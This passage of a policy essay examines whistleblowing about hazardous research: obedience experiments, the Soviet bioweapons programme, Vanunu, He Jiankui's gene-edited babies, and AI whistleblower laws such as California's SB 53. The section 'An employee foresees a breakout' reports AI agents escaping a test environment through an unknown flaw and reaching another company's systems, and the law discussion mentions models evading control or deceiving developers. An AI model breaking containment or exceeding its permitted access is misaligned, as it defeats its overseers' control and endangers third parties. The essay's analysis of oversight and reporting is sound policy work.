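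Industries that deal with the government may differ in other ways, such as being more closely regulated, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. Evidence from a later law supports the same conclusion. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports that the American rewards for exposing financial fraud that Congress authorised in 2010 reduced the likelihood of such fraud by 12–22%. In Beri and Baker's sample, money was a less common motive than conscience, but only four of the 30 people had used a legal procedure that could have paid them.

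Insiders in hazardous research probably also know things that official inspectors miss, but evidence about fraud is a poor guide in other ways. Dyck and colleagues could study only exposed frauds, and nobody knows how many stayed hidden. Corporate fraud also leaves traces in accounts that outsiders can read, and employees exposed only about a fifth of the cases. Fewer outsiders can observe an experiment in a closed laboratory, so its exposure would depend more on the staff.

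We can also learn little from fraud about people who disagree over a risk. A virologist may think an experiment is reckless while a colleague she respects thinks it will save lives. She might stay silent because she is afraid or because her colleague has half persuaded her, and protection from dismissal would help only in the first case.

### What insiders need before they speak

At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. In a 2012 study described by Young, Miceli, Near and colleagues advise organisations to teach employees what counts as enough evidence to speak out. Scientists can be just as sure of what an experiment involves, but they are often unsure how dangerous it is. Clear rules would make their position easier, because they could report what they know without first settling the argument about risk. A laboratory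 worker can tell whether the lab is trying to create a mirror organism, and an AI engineer can tell whether her company skipped a safety test it had promised to run.

She also needs somewhere to take the facts. A channel is not enough, since the Amsterdam students had a mailbox beside them and most did not use it. People may be more forthcoming when someone asks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, note that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, but warn that employees may also censor themselves in front of a reviewer. Worried staff could talk to the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, if the companies allow private conversations.

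Doubt that a report will achieve anything may deter people as often as fear does. Beri and Baker found this doubt in 12 of the 17 cases with enough evidence to judge. They found fear of retaliation in 13 of 18 cases, and the prospect of losing social standing in 14 of 21. All these people reported anyway, so the figures cannot show which worry most often keeps people silent. But they suggest that protecting whistleblowers' jobs would leave much of the problem unsolved. Beri and Baker expect whistleblowers in AI to face serious social consequences, because researchers there know one another and often spend weekends together.

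Having allies may matter more than any of this. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017), in *On the dynamics of disobedience*, repeated the unethical request with students in Palermo but measured only whether they refused. Of the students who faced the experimenter alone, 21% refused. This rose to 76% when two actors posing as students objected aloud and refused to write the message. When students learned only that the previous student had refused, the figure was 26%, and the difference from 21% could be due to chance.

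Besides setting an example, the actors gave reasons, showed that refusing brought no punishment, and would have seen the participant give in. Students might therefore have refused out of conformity as much as conscience, and two of them said they would have written the message if the actors had not objected. Colleagues who defend a dangerous experiment could presumably exert the same pressure to go along with it. Miceli, Near and colleagues also thought that co-workers who dismiss a concern discourage people from reporting it.

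Obedience also depends on the request. In an earlier experiment, described in *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an authority ordered participants to make increasingly hostile remarks to another person, and only 30% obeyed to the end. The target's distress may have been easier to grasp than the danger to students who had not yet volunteered. The people threatened by hazardous research are usually even more distant.

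If having allies makes people more willing to report wrongdoing, as it makes them more willing to refuse to take part, careful people who resign together could leave the remaining doubters more isolated. For the same reason, it would help to have at least two people working on any hazardous experiment who understand it well enough to object. Programmes that divide knowledge to prevent leaks make such support less likely, because a worried employee cannot easily find out whether anyone shares her concern.

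### Would a promise to report help?

None of these studies tests whether people who have promised to report a danger, as some protein designers have, are more likely to do so.

The nearest evidence comes from another part of Bocchiaro and Zimbardo's experiment in Palermo. Before the experimenter arrived, a professor asked each student to testify falsely that a colleague had defamed him, admitting that she had done nothing to him and that he saw her as an obstacle to his career. Almost every student refused. When the experimenter then asked for the deceptive message, 42% refused, twice the rate among students who had not met the professor. That figure excludes the five students who had agreed to lie for him, but counting them as obedient would have lowered it only to 40%.

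People may therefore act more bravely when they have just taken a stand, perhaps because they want to be consistent. But the professor may simply have made the students more suspicious. The students had also refused a real request a few minutes earlier, which is different from signing a promise years before a danger appears. Refusing may be easier than reporting, since fewer students in Amsterdam reported than refused.

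Evidence about other promises is mixed. Some honesty oaths reduced tax evasion when people were tempted within minutes of taking them, but most of Rosenbaum's pledgers had disowned their promise five years later. If a promise to report works at all, it would probably work best when scientists renew it at the start of each hazardous project, in front of their colleagues on that project. They could also agree then on what they would report and to whom, which would be useful even if the promise had no effect.

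Researchers could test this by adapting the Amsterdam experiment. They could ask a randomly chosen half of the students to sign a promise to report unethical research, then bring everyone into the laboratory a month later. They would need about 215 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 9% reporting rate.

A promise to report has an advantage over a promise to abstain, because the person who makes it can stay in her job and does not have to be replaced. But an employer who knows who the signatories are could keep them away from sensitive work. If all staff made the promise, no one would be singled out, though some would sign only because their employer required it.

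## Secret and concealed programmes: who knew, who told, and what followed

In the Amsterdam experiment, students could report to a committee that was already reviewing the research. Insiders in a secret programme may have no such committee, and the outsiders they tell may be unable or unwilling to stop the work. The Soviet biological weapons programme, Israel's nuclear programme and a Chinese experiment on human embryos all came to light, so we can see what followed, but we can't tell from these cases how many other secrets have been kept.

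### Fourteen years of Soviet silence

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, a few months after its leaders secretly approved a massive expansion of their own programme. Leitenberg (2014) counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in his testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Some belonged to ministries and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

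A review of *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the programme's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. The Federation of American Scientists gives lower estimates, including one of just over 40,000 people, of whom 9,000 were scientists.

The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, did not come forward until 1989. If 65,000 people had each had an independent 1% chance of reporting the programme in those 14 years, about 650 would have done so. For a 50% chance that nobody reported it, each person's chance would have had to be about 1 in 94,000. If only the 9,000 scientists could have reported it, each scientist's chance would have had to be about 1 in 13,000, still far below the 1% used to illustrate Rotblat's scheme.

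Many Biopreparat staff did not know the whole truth. Each institute did some civilian work as a cover for outsiders, and its staff were given a second cover story, that the secret work was defensive. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that it was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute with 4,200 staff, 30 people had this clearance. If the proportion was the same at every institute, about 460 people officially knew. If each had a 1% chance of reporting the programme, there would still have been a 99% chance of at least one report. The cover story may not have fooled many of the others. Igor Domaradskij, who headed Biopreparat's research council, thought only a novice could have failed to understand what the work was for.

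Scientists who understood what they were working on may not have thought it wrong. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. All of them had to attend briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was doing the same research and the Soviet Union had to keep up. Some found this crude but could do little to check it. Biopreparat scientists also claim that nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the provisions that set out what it banned.

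The KGB also had two departments in every institute, which controlled security, documents and communications. Colleagues therefore heard the same propaganda and feared the same police, so they were likely to stay silent together.

Some of the most senior Soviet biologists had lobbied for the programme, although Rotblat had hoped that scientists' loyalty to mankind would make them the best informants. Several scientists told Zilinskas and Leitenberg that Yuri Ovchinnikov, the most influential of these biologists, had no personal interest in weapons but wanted political power and money for the scientists he favoured. Soviet biology was behind the West in genetic engineering, and generals would pay for the research if they thought it had a military use.

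### Pasechnik tells the British

Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. On a visit to France in 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. Leitenberg dates the defection to late October, and Zilinskas to March. British officials flew him to England and spent several years questioning him. According to FAS, he revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

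American officials had complained to Moscow several times about a 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, and Soviet diplomats had accused them of harming the treaty. The account from Pasechnik, an institute director, was much harder to dismiss. In the spring of 1990 Britain and the United States jointly asked the Soviet government to end the programme. They did so privately, partly to avoid weakening Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, who was negotiating large cuts in other weapons. The public did not learn Pasechnik's name until 1994.

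Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior British and American officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. Soviet officials also lied to one another. In 1990 Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took a written denial to a deputy foreign minister, who told Alibek he knew that none of it was true. Military officers habitually lied to the Politburo about the programme.

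Boris Yeltsin became the leader of independent Russia at the end of 1991. Under American pressure, he admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until March 1992. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge, but they kept their posts. More insiders defected, and Britain and the United States concluded that work was still going on in September 1992.

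That month the three governments issued a joint statement, which FAS reproduces. Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research and closed its testing site. It said it had halved the number of people in military biology and cut the research budget by 30%. Yeltsin also ordered an investigation of Pasechnik's old institute and invited British and American experts to take part. Alibek defected that autumn and supplied further details.

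Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time. Leitenberg describes the statement as committing Russia to open its military laboratories too, but the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that working groups would merely consider reciprocal inspections there. A minister told Parliament that by April 1994 British and American experts had visited five sites in Russia, all of them non-military (Hansard, 1994). Russian negotiators then demanded agreement on definitions and procedures before anyone could enter a military laboratory, and the talks ended in 1996.

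David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits, thought the process was a significant achievement because it produced evidence of Soviet cheating. According to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*, he also thought it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully acknowledged the programme.

American and European aid helped to convert the Biopreparat and agricultural institutes to legitimate work and gave the donors enough access to verify the change, but three military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that all Soviet research had been defensive. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who think Russia may have kept part of an offensive programme, but add that "perhaps the situation is better than might be feared".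 In its 2025 arms control report, the US State Department still expressed concerns about Russian research, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The defectors' reports led to an admission and visits, which passes the looser of the two tests of successful whistleblowing. It is less clear whether they also helped to end the work, as the strict test requires. The Soviet Union collapsed two years after Pasechnik left, and more than half of Biopreparat's scientists departed after that. A bankrupt state might have closed many of the institutes anyway. The defectors probably made the most difference in getting foreign experts into the civilian institutes, because Britain and the United States would otherwise have had little idea what to ask to see.

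### Vanunu and the reactor at Dimona

Mordechai Vanunu made his evidence public, and it did less to restrain the programme he exposed. He started work as a technician at Israel's secret nuclear research centre near Dimona in 1976 and covertly took photographs inside it. In 1986 he gave them to the London *Sunday Times*. On 30 September, five days before the paper published its story, agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, drugged and kidnapped him. *40 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that an Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, 11 of them spent in solitary confinement. Since his release in 2004, Israel has not allowed him to leave the country or speak to foreigners.

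Many of Vanunu's colleagues must have known or guessed what the centre produced, but no other employee seems to have taken such evidence to a newspaper. They had obvious reasons to keep quiet, since revealing the secret was a serious crime and many Israelis believed the weapons protected their country from destruction. After 1986 they also had Vanunu's punishment to consider, and his kidnapping could deter others even though it came too late to keep his photographs out of the paper.

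Vanunu told Al Jazeera after his release that he had wanted to end the programme and free the Middle East of nuclear weapons. He said he had known the risk and did not regret what he had done. By his own standard, the disclosure failed. Forty years later, The National's *Ageing reactor, six submarines and 50 missiles* (2026) reported on new research that pointed to further construction at Dimona.

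Vanunu's disclosure failed largely because of Israel's legal position and American policy, not the quality of his evidence. Israel had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not broken a promise under that treaty and inspectors had no right to enter Dimona. The United States had the most influence over Israel and was the one government that might have stopped the programme, but it had long known about the site and had chosen to tolerate it. Little of the great deal that Vanunu revealed to the world would change American policy.

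### Sixty people and a pregnancy

Most of the people outside He Jiankui's team who knew about his experiment had much less to fear than a Soviet biologist or an Israeli technician. In 2017 He, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, China, began recruiting couples in which the man had HIV, to edit a gene in their embryos so that the children would resist infection. Many scientists thought this reckless because fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm, and any error in the editing could harm the child and pass to later generations.

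He Jiankui's publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what He was doing. Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the 'circle of trust' behind the world's first gene-edited babies*, traced what many of them did. Some of the best-placed were in the United States.

| Person | What he knew | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Quake, Stanford, He's former supervisor | The plan from early on, and the pregnancy in April 2018 | Advised against it, then urged He to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
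| William Hurlbut, Stanford, bioethicist | That He wanted to do the experiment | Tried to slow him down through friendly discussion |
| Matthew Porteus, Stanford, children's doctor | The plan, in January 2018 | Argued angrily for at least half an hour, then assumed he had dissuaded him |
| Craig Mello, University of Massachusetts, Nobel laureate | The pregnancy | Objected, and asked He not to keep him informed |
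| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | He's ambitions, in August 2017 | Warned him about the ethics, but looked for investors |

Several of them tried to talk him out of it, but Cohen describes nobody on the list who reported the experiment to a regulator. If 60 people had each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one report would have been about 45%. At the Amsterdam students' rate of 9.4%, it would have been above 99%. These figures are too high, because some of the 60 only had suspicions and others approved of the work, but they suggest that shared causes kept people silent.

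Fear of losing their jobs was probably not the main reason senior American professors stayed silent. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, notes that those who had spoken publicly said they had felt uneasy and been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. Porteus and Hurlbut did not realise in January 2018 that the trial had already begun. He Jiankui told Porteus that an ethics committee had approved it, but the hospital later said it suspected that someone had forged the signatures. Hurlbut told Cohen that people had not been clear what to do. Stanford investigated its three researchers and cleared them, but published no details.

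The rules were also unclear. Chinese regulations arguably prohibited the experiment, but in 2017 a committee of the US National Academies had concluded that trials of this kind "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which He claimed to have met. Hurlbut's son Benjamin, a historian of biomedicine, thinks the report helped bring about the experiment by not setting clear enough limits. Richard Hynes, who helped write it, replied that nothing in it gave He permission. Even if Hynes is right, a professor in California who heard of the plan would have had to decide whether it broke Chinese rules and then find a Chinese official to tell.

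Personal and business ties may also have made people reluctant to speak out. Quake had trained He, and He's company used technology Quake had invented. Mello sat on the company's scientific advisory board, and Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*, report that Mello remained an adviser after objecting to the experiment. Michael Deem, He's doctoral supervisor, attended the first meeting at which couples heard about the trial. According to Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, a source later claimed that Deem had regularly received data from the trial, which his lawyers deny.

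A report in January 2018 might have prevented the first pregnancy, which He Jiankui announced to several confidants in April. A report that spring might still have prevented a second woman in the trial from becoming pregnant. The news eventually came from a journalist, Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review*, who found the trial in an official Chinese registry where He Jiankui had entered it. Regalado published his story on 26 November 2018, about a month after the birth of twin girls. The Associated Press, which He had promised an exclusive, reported the births the same day.

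China's government ordered He's team to stop work three days later (Associated Press, *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment*, 2018). A court later sentenced He to three years in prison, and China tightened its rules on embryo research. The exposure also ended a plan by He and John Zhang, who runs a New York fertility clinic, to open a fertility clinic together in China. They had begun talks in August 2018 and had discussed the idea with officials on the island of Hainan. Zhang told Cohen that they would not work together again after the scandal.

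*International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed* (Schaefer, Labude and colleagues, 2020) proposed giving scientists somewhere to take such concerns. In 2021 a World Health Organization expert committee also recommended a confidential international channel. It is unclear whether one now exists. A channel would have helped Porteus or Hurlbut if they had wanted to report, but it would not have helped them judge whether He Jiankui was serious.

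### Who could act, and who wanted to

Disclosure had the most effect in China, where the government had authority over the scientist and a reason to use it. The state had little to lose by stopping He, and protecting him would have embarrassed it internationally. Publicity may have mattered more than information, because officials may already have known about the work. In a text message, He wrote that he had discussed when to announce the births with a "Mayor Xie". Two people close to He identified Xie as a deputy mayor of a Shenzhen district. The geneticist George Church thinks the authorities knew all along, but he infers this from China's powers of surveillance and has no direct evidence. If officials did know, a confidential report to them might have achieved nothing.

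Britain and the United States wanted the Soviet programme to end, but they had other aims in their dealings with Moscow and could not order it to comply. They could appeal to a treaty, which nobody could do in Israel's case. In 1992, when Russia needed Western goodwill and money, the two governments obtained an admission and access to civilian sites. Their influence over the military laboratories faded as Yeltsin's government became less cooperative.

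These results had little to do with how much danger the person who spoke was in. Vanunu suffered the most, yet his disclosure had the least effect, while Regalado only had to search a public registry. An insider deciding whether to take such a risk should therefore ask who could stop the work and what they would lose by stopping it. Vanunu's photographs might have achieved more if Israel had belonged to a treaty that its main ally wanted to enforce.

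### Programmes that never began

Supporters of whistleblowing can reply that its main benefit is deterrence, which these cases don't capture because they include only programmes that went ahead. A government that expects someone to expose a secret programme may never start one, and a programme that never started has no defectors and no laboratories to inspect.

The Soviet decision gives this reply some support. Zilinskas lists six factors behind it, including the high probability of keeping the programme secret. If Soviet leaders had expected someone to report the programme within a year or two, they might have decided differently. But the documents on the decision are still classified, so he had to infer its causes from interviews, memoirs and other records. He cannot say how much secrecy mattered compared with the other five factors.

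Better evidence comes from 1986, when the Politburo began to discuss destroying its stocks of biological weapons. Soviet leaders expected the chemical weapons treaty then being negotiated to lead to foreign inspections. Fear of discovery therefore influenced the programme three years before Pasechnik defected. But the leaders planned to destroy only the weapons and keep the rest of the programme, and advanced research continued. They also feared inspectors, whom they could not screen or frighten as they could their own staff.

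Deterrence also depends on what happens after exposure. Suppose a government values a secret programme at G, thinks the chance of exposure is e, and expects exposure to cost it L. It will start the programme if

G > eL.

If a government gains 10 from a secret programme and would lose 50 if it were exposed, a chance of exposure above 20% will deter it. If it would lose only 15, the chance has to be above 67%. If it would lose less than 10, even certain exposure is not enough. A government that has watched Israel keep its programme after Vanunu's disclosure, or Russia keep its military laboratories closed, may reasonably think that the loss from exposure is small. Weak responses to whistleblowers' reports therefore also reduce the unseen benefit of deterring other programmes.

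The reply needs a test, because otherwise its supporters could excuse any failure by pointing to programmes that nobody can see. Historians could search opened archives for proposals that officials rejected for fear of a leak. They would also need to count the proposals that went ahead despite that fear, and to allow for the possibility that officials recorded a more respectable reason than fear of being caught.

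A change in the law would allow a stronger test. American rewards for exposing financial fraud seem to have deterred it. Researchers could look for a similar effect by comparing laboratories before and after a new law protects or rewards people who report dangerous experiments, using similar laboratories outside the law as a control. The number of reports would be a poor measure of success, because it might rise if more people speak up or fall if there is less to report. Researchers would need random inspections to find out how much forbidden work was going on. Such inspections are feasible at laboratories that depend on public money, but a state hiding a weapons programme will not admit inspectors.

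## Laws and channels for reporting unsafe research

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, the company wanted him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He had worked there for two years on governance and forecasting, and no longer trusted it to develop AI responsibly. If he refused, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, about 85% of his family's net worth. He refused so that he could still criticise the company.

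OpenAI seems to have used such agreements since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Anyone who signed also promised not to mention that the agreement existed, which helps explain why outsiders didn't hear about it for years. More than 500 people may have signed. The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May 2024, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day, Sam Altman said the company would not take back anyone's earned shares. OpenAI then promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and to release most former employees from that ban. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own severance agreements.

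On 4 June, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, create anonymous ways to report concerns, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. Eleven signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

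Publicity led OpenAI to change its agreements within days, but the law still allowed any AI company to propose similar ones. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. The SEC has not disclosed any action on the complaint.

### Four sets of rules

Legislators have since tried to give AI employees firmer protection than a company's promise. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting catastrophic risks, or using contracts to stop them from doing so. Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a broader bill in the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

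New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI models that takes effect in January 2027, appears to contain no whistleblower rule. But unlike most states' laws, New York's general labour law protects people who report a serious danger even if it breaks no law. In the European Union, the 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an online tool for confidential reports in November 2025.

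The table shows the rules as of December 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal act | New York labour law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Pending | In force | In force, through national laws |
| Who can use it | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Anyone who learns of a breach through work, including contractors |
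| What counts | A danger from a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident; any breach of the act | Failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger"; breaches of federal law; security lapses | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety; breaches of law | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones |
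| Who may receive the report | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, police, attorney general, Congress, managers | Managers; public bodies, usually after the employer | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public as a last resort |
| Remedies | Court orders against retaliation, legal fees, and remedies under other state laws | Job back, double back pay, damages | Job back, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Vary by country; the employer must justify its action |
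| Reward | None | None | None | None |

Retaliation is hard to prove, because an employer can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal. Under both SB 53 and the federal bill, an employee only has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. Under SB 53, the company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A court can also intervene before trial if there is reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law.

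Late amendments weakened SB 53. They removed contractors from its whistleblower protections and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The fine applies only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single violation can cost a developer less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that the amendments left too few people eligible and weakened the safeguards. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) is also critical, but credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff about their rights.

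A narrow definition of who can use a law has undermined whistleblower protection before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. According to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two senators who had written the provision complained that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases. Many of these involved employees of a private subsidiary rather than the listed company itself. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

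### An employee foresees a breakout

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects reports of dangers as well as crimes, but only those made by government employees. Sarbanes-Oxley could help staff at listed companies, but it would not cover a report about a weak test environment, because reports must concern securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules (Bloomberg Government, *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*).

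In California, an employee's legal protection would depend first on her job. SB 53 would probably protect an engineer who assesses whether models are dangerous, but perhaps not a colleague who maintains the network and notices the same weakness. This could leave many potential informants unprotected. In the earlier example of 200 insiders who each have a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report falls from 87% to 39% if the law protects only 50 of them and the others stay silent.

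She would then have to show that she had reasonable cause to think the danger was great enough. The act covers models that evade their developer's control or carry out cyberattacks without human oversight, which includes a breakout. But it also requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July breakout does not seem to have caused anything close to that. She might argue that a model able to exploit unknown flaws could as easily have shut down hospitals, but a court might not agree.

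SB 53 also protects reports of any breach of its own rules, although Sayidali and colleagues write that it protects safety disclosures only above that threshold. Large developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. If OpenAI promised a containment check in its plan and then skipped it, she could report the omission without predicting how many people a breakout might hurt. California's general whistleblower law would protect her network colleague too, because it covers all employees who report violations. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, so it would help an employee of the company that Bullock and Arnold imagined, which misdescribed its test results before releasing a dangerous model.

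The federal bill would suit her better. She could point to a particular model, test and weakness in containment, which would make the danger specific, and she would not have to show that it could cause a catastrophe. The bill also covers dangers that break no law, and LawAI, which has published advice on designing such laws, considers this its most important feature. However, she would also need reason to believe that OpenAI had failed "to appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete this condition, which they say has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The company could patch one flaw, call that an appropriate response, and argue that she had nothing left to report.

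If she worked in New York, the state's labour law would protect her for reporting that the test posed a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She would normally have to tell OpenAI before going to a public body, but not if the danger was imminent and serious. New York also protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that poses such a danger. The federal bill does not explicitly protect refusal, so an engineer who declined to start the test might be worse off than one who started it and then reported it.

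The EU directive would protect an OpenAI employee who reported a concern if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company was breaking the AI Act or was very likely to do so. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a failure to contain a model could break that rule. But it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied. An employee in San Francisco would also have to persuade a European court that the directive covered her.

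The person best placed to foresee the breakout might not work for OpenAI. Researchers at independent testing organisations often examine models before release, but SB 53 does not cover them. Gitau and colleagues read the federal bill as excluding them too, because they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer they would report. OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September to admit outside evaluators, who could therefore have close access to dangerous work but little legal protection if they reported it. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

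Even a protected report might not have stopped the test. SB 53 allows the attorney general to sue for fines but not to halt research. The EU can restrict or recall a model on the market, but that might not help while the model is still in a laboratory. A warning a week before the July test would probably have prevented the breakout only if someone inside OpenAI had acted on it.

A company's own duty to report a breakout is also limited. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but only if the incident has killed or injured someone. Late amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm. The act separately requires a report if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If a breakout involves neither injury nor such deception, the state may learn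 of it only from an employee or the press.

### Congress runs out of time

Twenty-two groups have backed Grassley's bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has passed similar laws sector by sector, including one for nuclear energy in 1978.

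In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the original bill in the Senate by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

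The defence bill became a less reliable way to pass the whistleblower rules after the midterm elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Congress had still not finished it at the start of December, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes lawmakers trying to add controls on chip exports. If the whistleblower rules do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who will then control both chambers, have promised more oversight of AI companies, and Grassley's bill already has Democratic sponsors.

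Congress could also weaken existing protections. The Frontier Act, the pending House bill on audits and suspensions, would replace state frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of Lori Trahan, one of its authors, quoted in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was reworking the bill in November so that it would override only state laws less strict than its own rules. It is unclear how either version would affect SB 53's whistleblower rules.

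### Rewards need a fine to share

Legal protection at best puts an employee back where she was. An AI researcher's pay may consist largely of shares, and Gitau and colleagues say that courts disagree about whether compensation must include shares she has not yet earned. Suppose a company fires a researcher with a $300,000 salary, and she wins her case a year later but has lost $1.5 million in unearned shares. The federal bill would give her $600,000 in double back pay. If the court refused to count the shares, she would still be $1.2 million worse off, unless she recovered them some other way.

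The SEC can offer much more. When information from a whistleblower leads to penalties above $1 million, she receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. Let p be the chance that her report leads to a penalty, F the size of the penalty, r her share and L what she expects to lose by reporting. On money alone, reporting is worthwhile if

p × r × F > L.

A whistleblower who risks losing $2 million, as Kokotajlo did, and expects a 30% chance of receiving a 20% share of the penalty would need that penalty to exceed $33 million for the expected reward to cover the potential loss. Securities cases can produce penalties that large, but the maximum fine for a breach of SB 53 is $1 million. Even a 30% share of that would be only $300,000, or $90,000 after allowing for the risk of failure. If the dangerous research is legal, there is no penalty and therefore no reward.

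Such rewards could also encourage delay. If an employee reports a weak test environment before the test, she may prevent the breakout, and there may be nothing to fine. If she waits until the model has damaged another company's systems, the penalty could be large. A fixed payment for a confirmed danger, like the million dollars Szilard proposed for reports of secret weapons, would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to decide whether a disaster that never happened had been likely.

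Existing schemes could still apply to some hazardous research indirectly. The False Claims Act, which rewards employees who expose fraud against the government, might cover an AI company that lied about safety tests to win a federal contract, or a laboratory that obtained a grant by falsely stating that its project was not dangerous gain-of-function research. Employees would be rewarded only for exposing the lie, so those who reported an equally dangerous project would receive nothing if its managers had told the truth.

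Biologists who work on federal grants may already have better protection than AI engineers. A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors and grant recipients who report substantial and specific dangers or breaches of law. It could protect a technician who reported a reckless experiment at a federally funded university laboratory, but not at a privately funded laboratory. AI companies with federal contracts may fall under the same law, but it is unclear whether it would protect an employee who warned about a model unrelated to the contract.

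### Company channels

Most warnings will probably have to go through the employer, since it can act fastest. According to AIWI, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing policy by January 2026. Anthropic had shared details of its policy and promised to publish it.

AIWI's review of OpenAI's policy found that the company's promise not to retaliate may not be legally binding, and that it was unclear how independent the people who handle reports are from executives, lawyers and personnel managers. The company might also treat an investigation as confidential legal advice, so an employee who later went to court might be unable to see the findings. AIWI campaigns for stronger policies and has a reason to look for faults, but a lawyer could check these defects against the policy's text.

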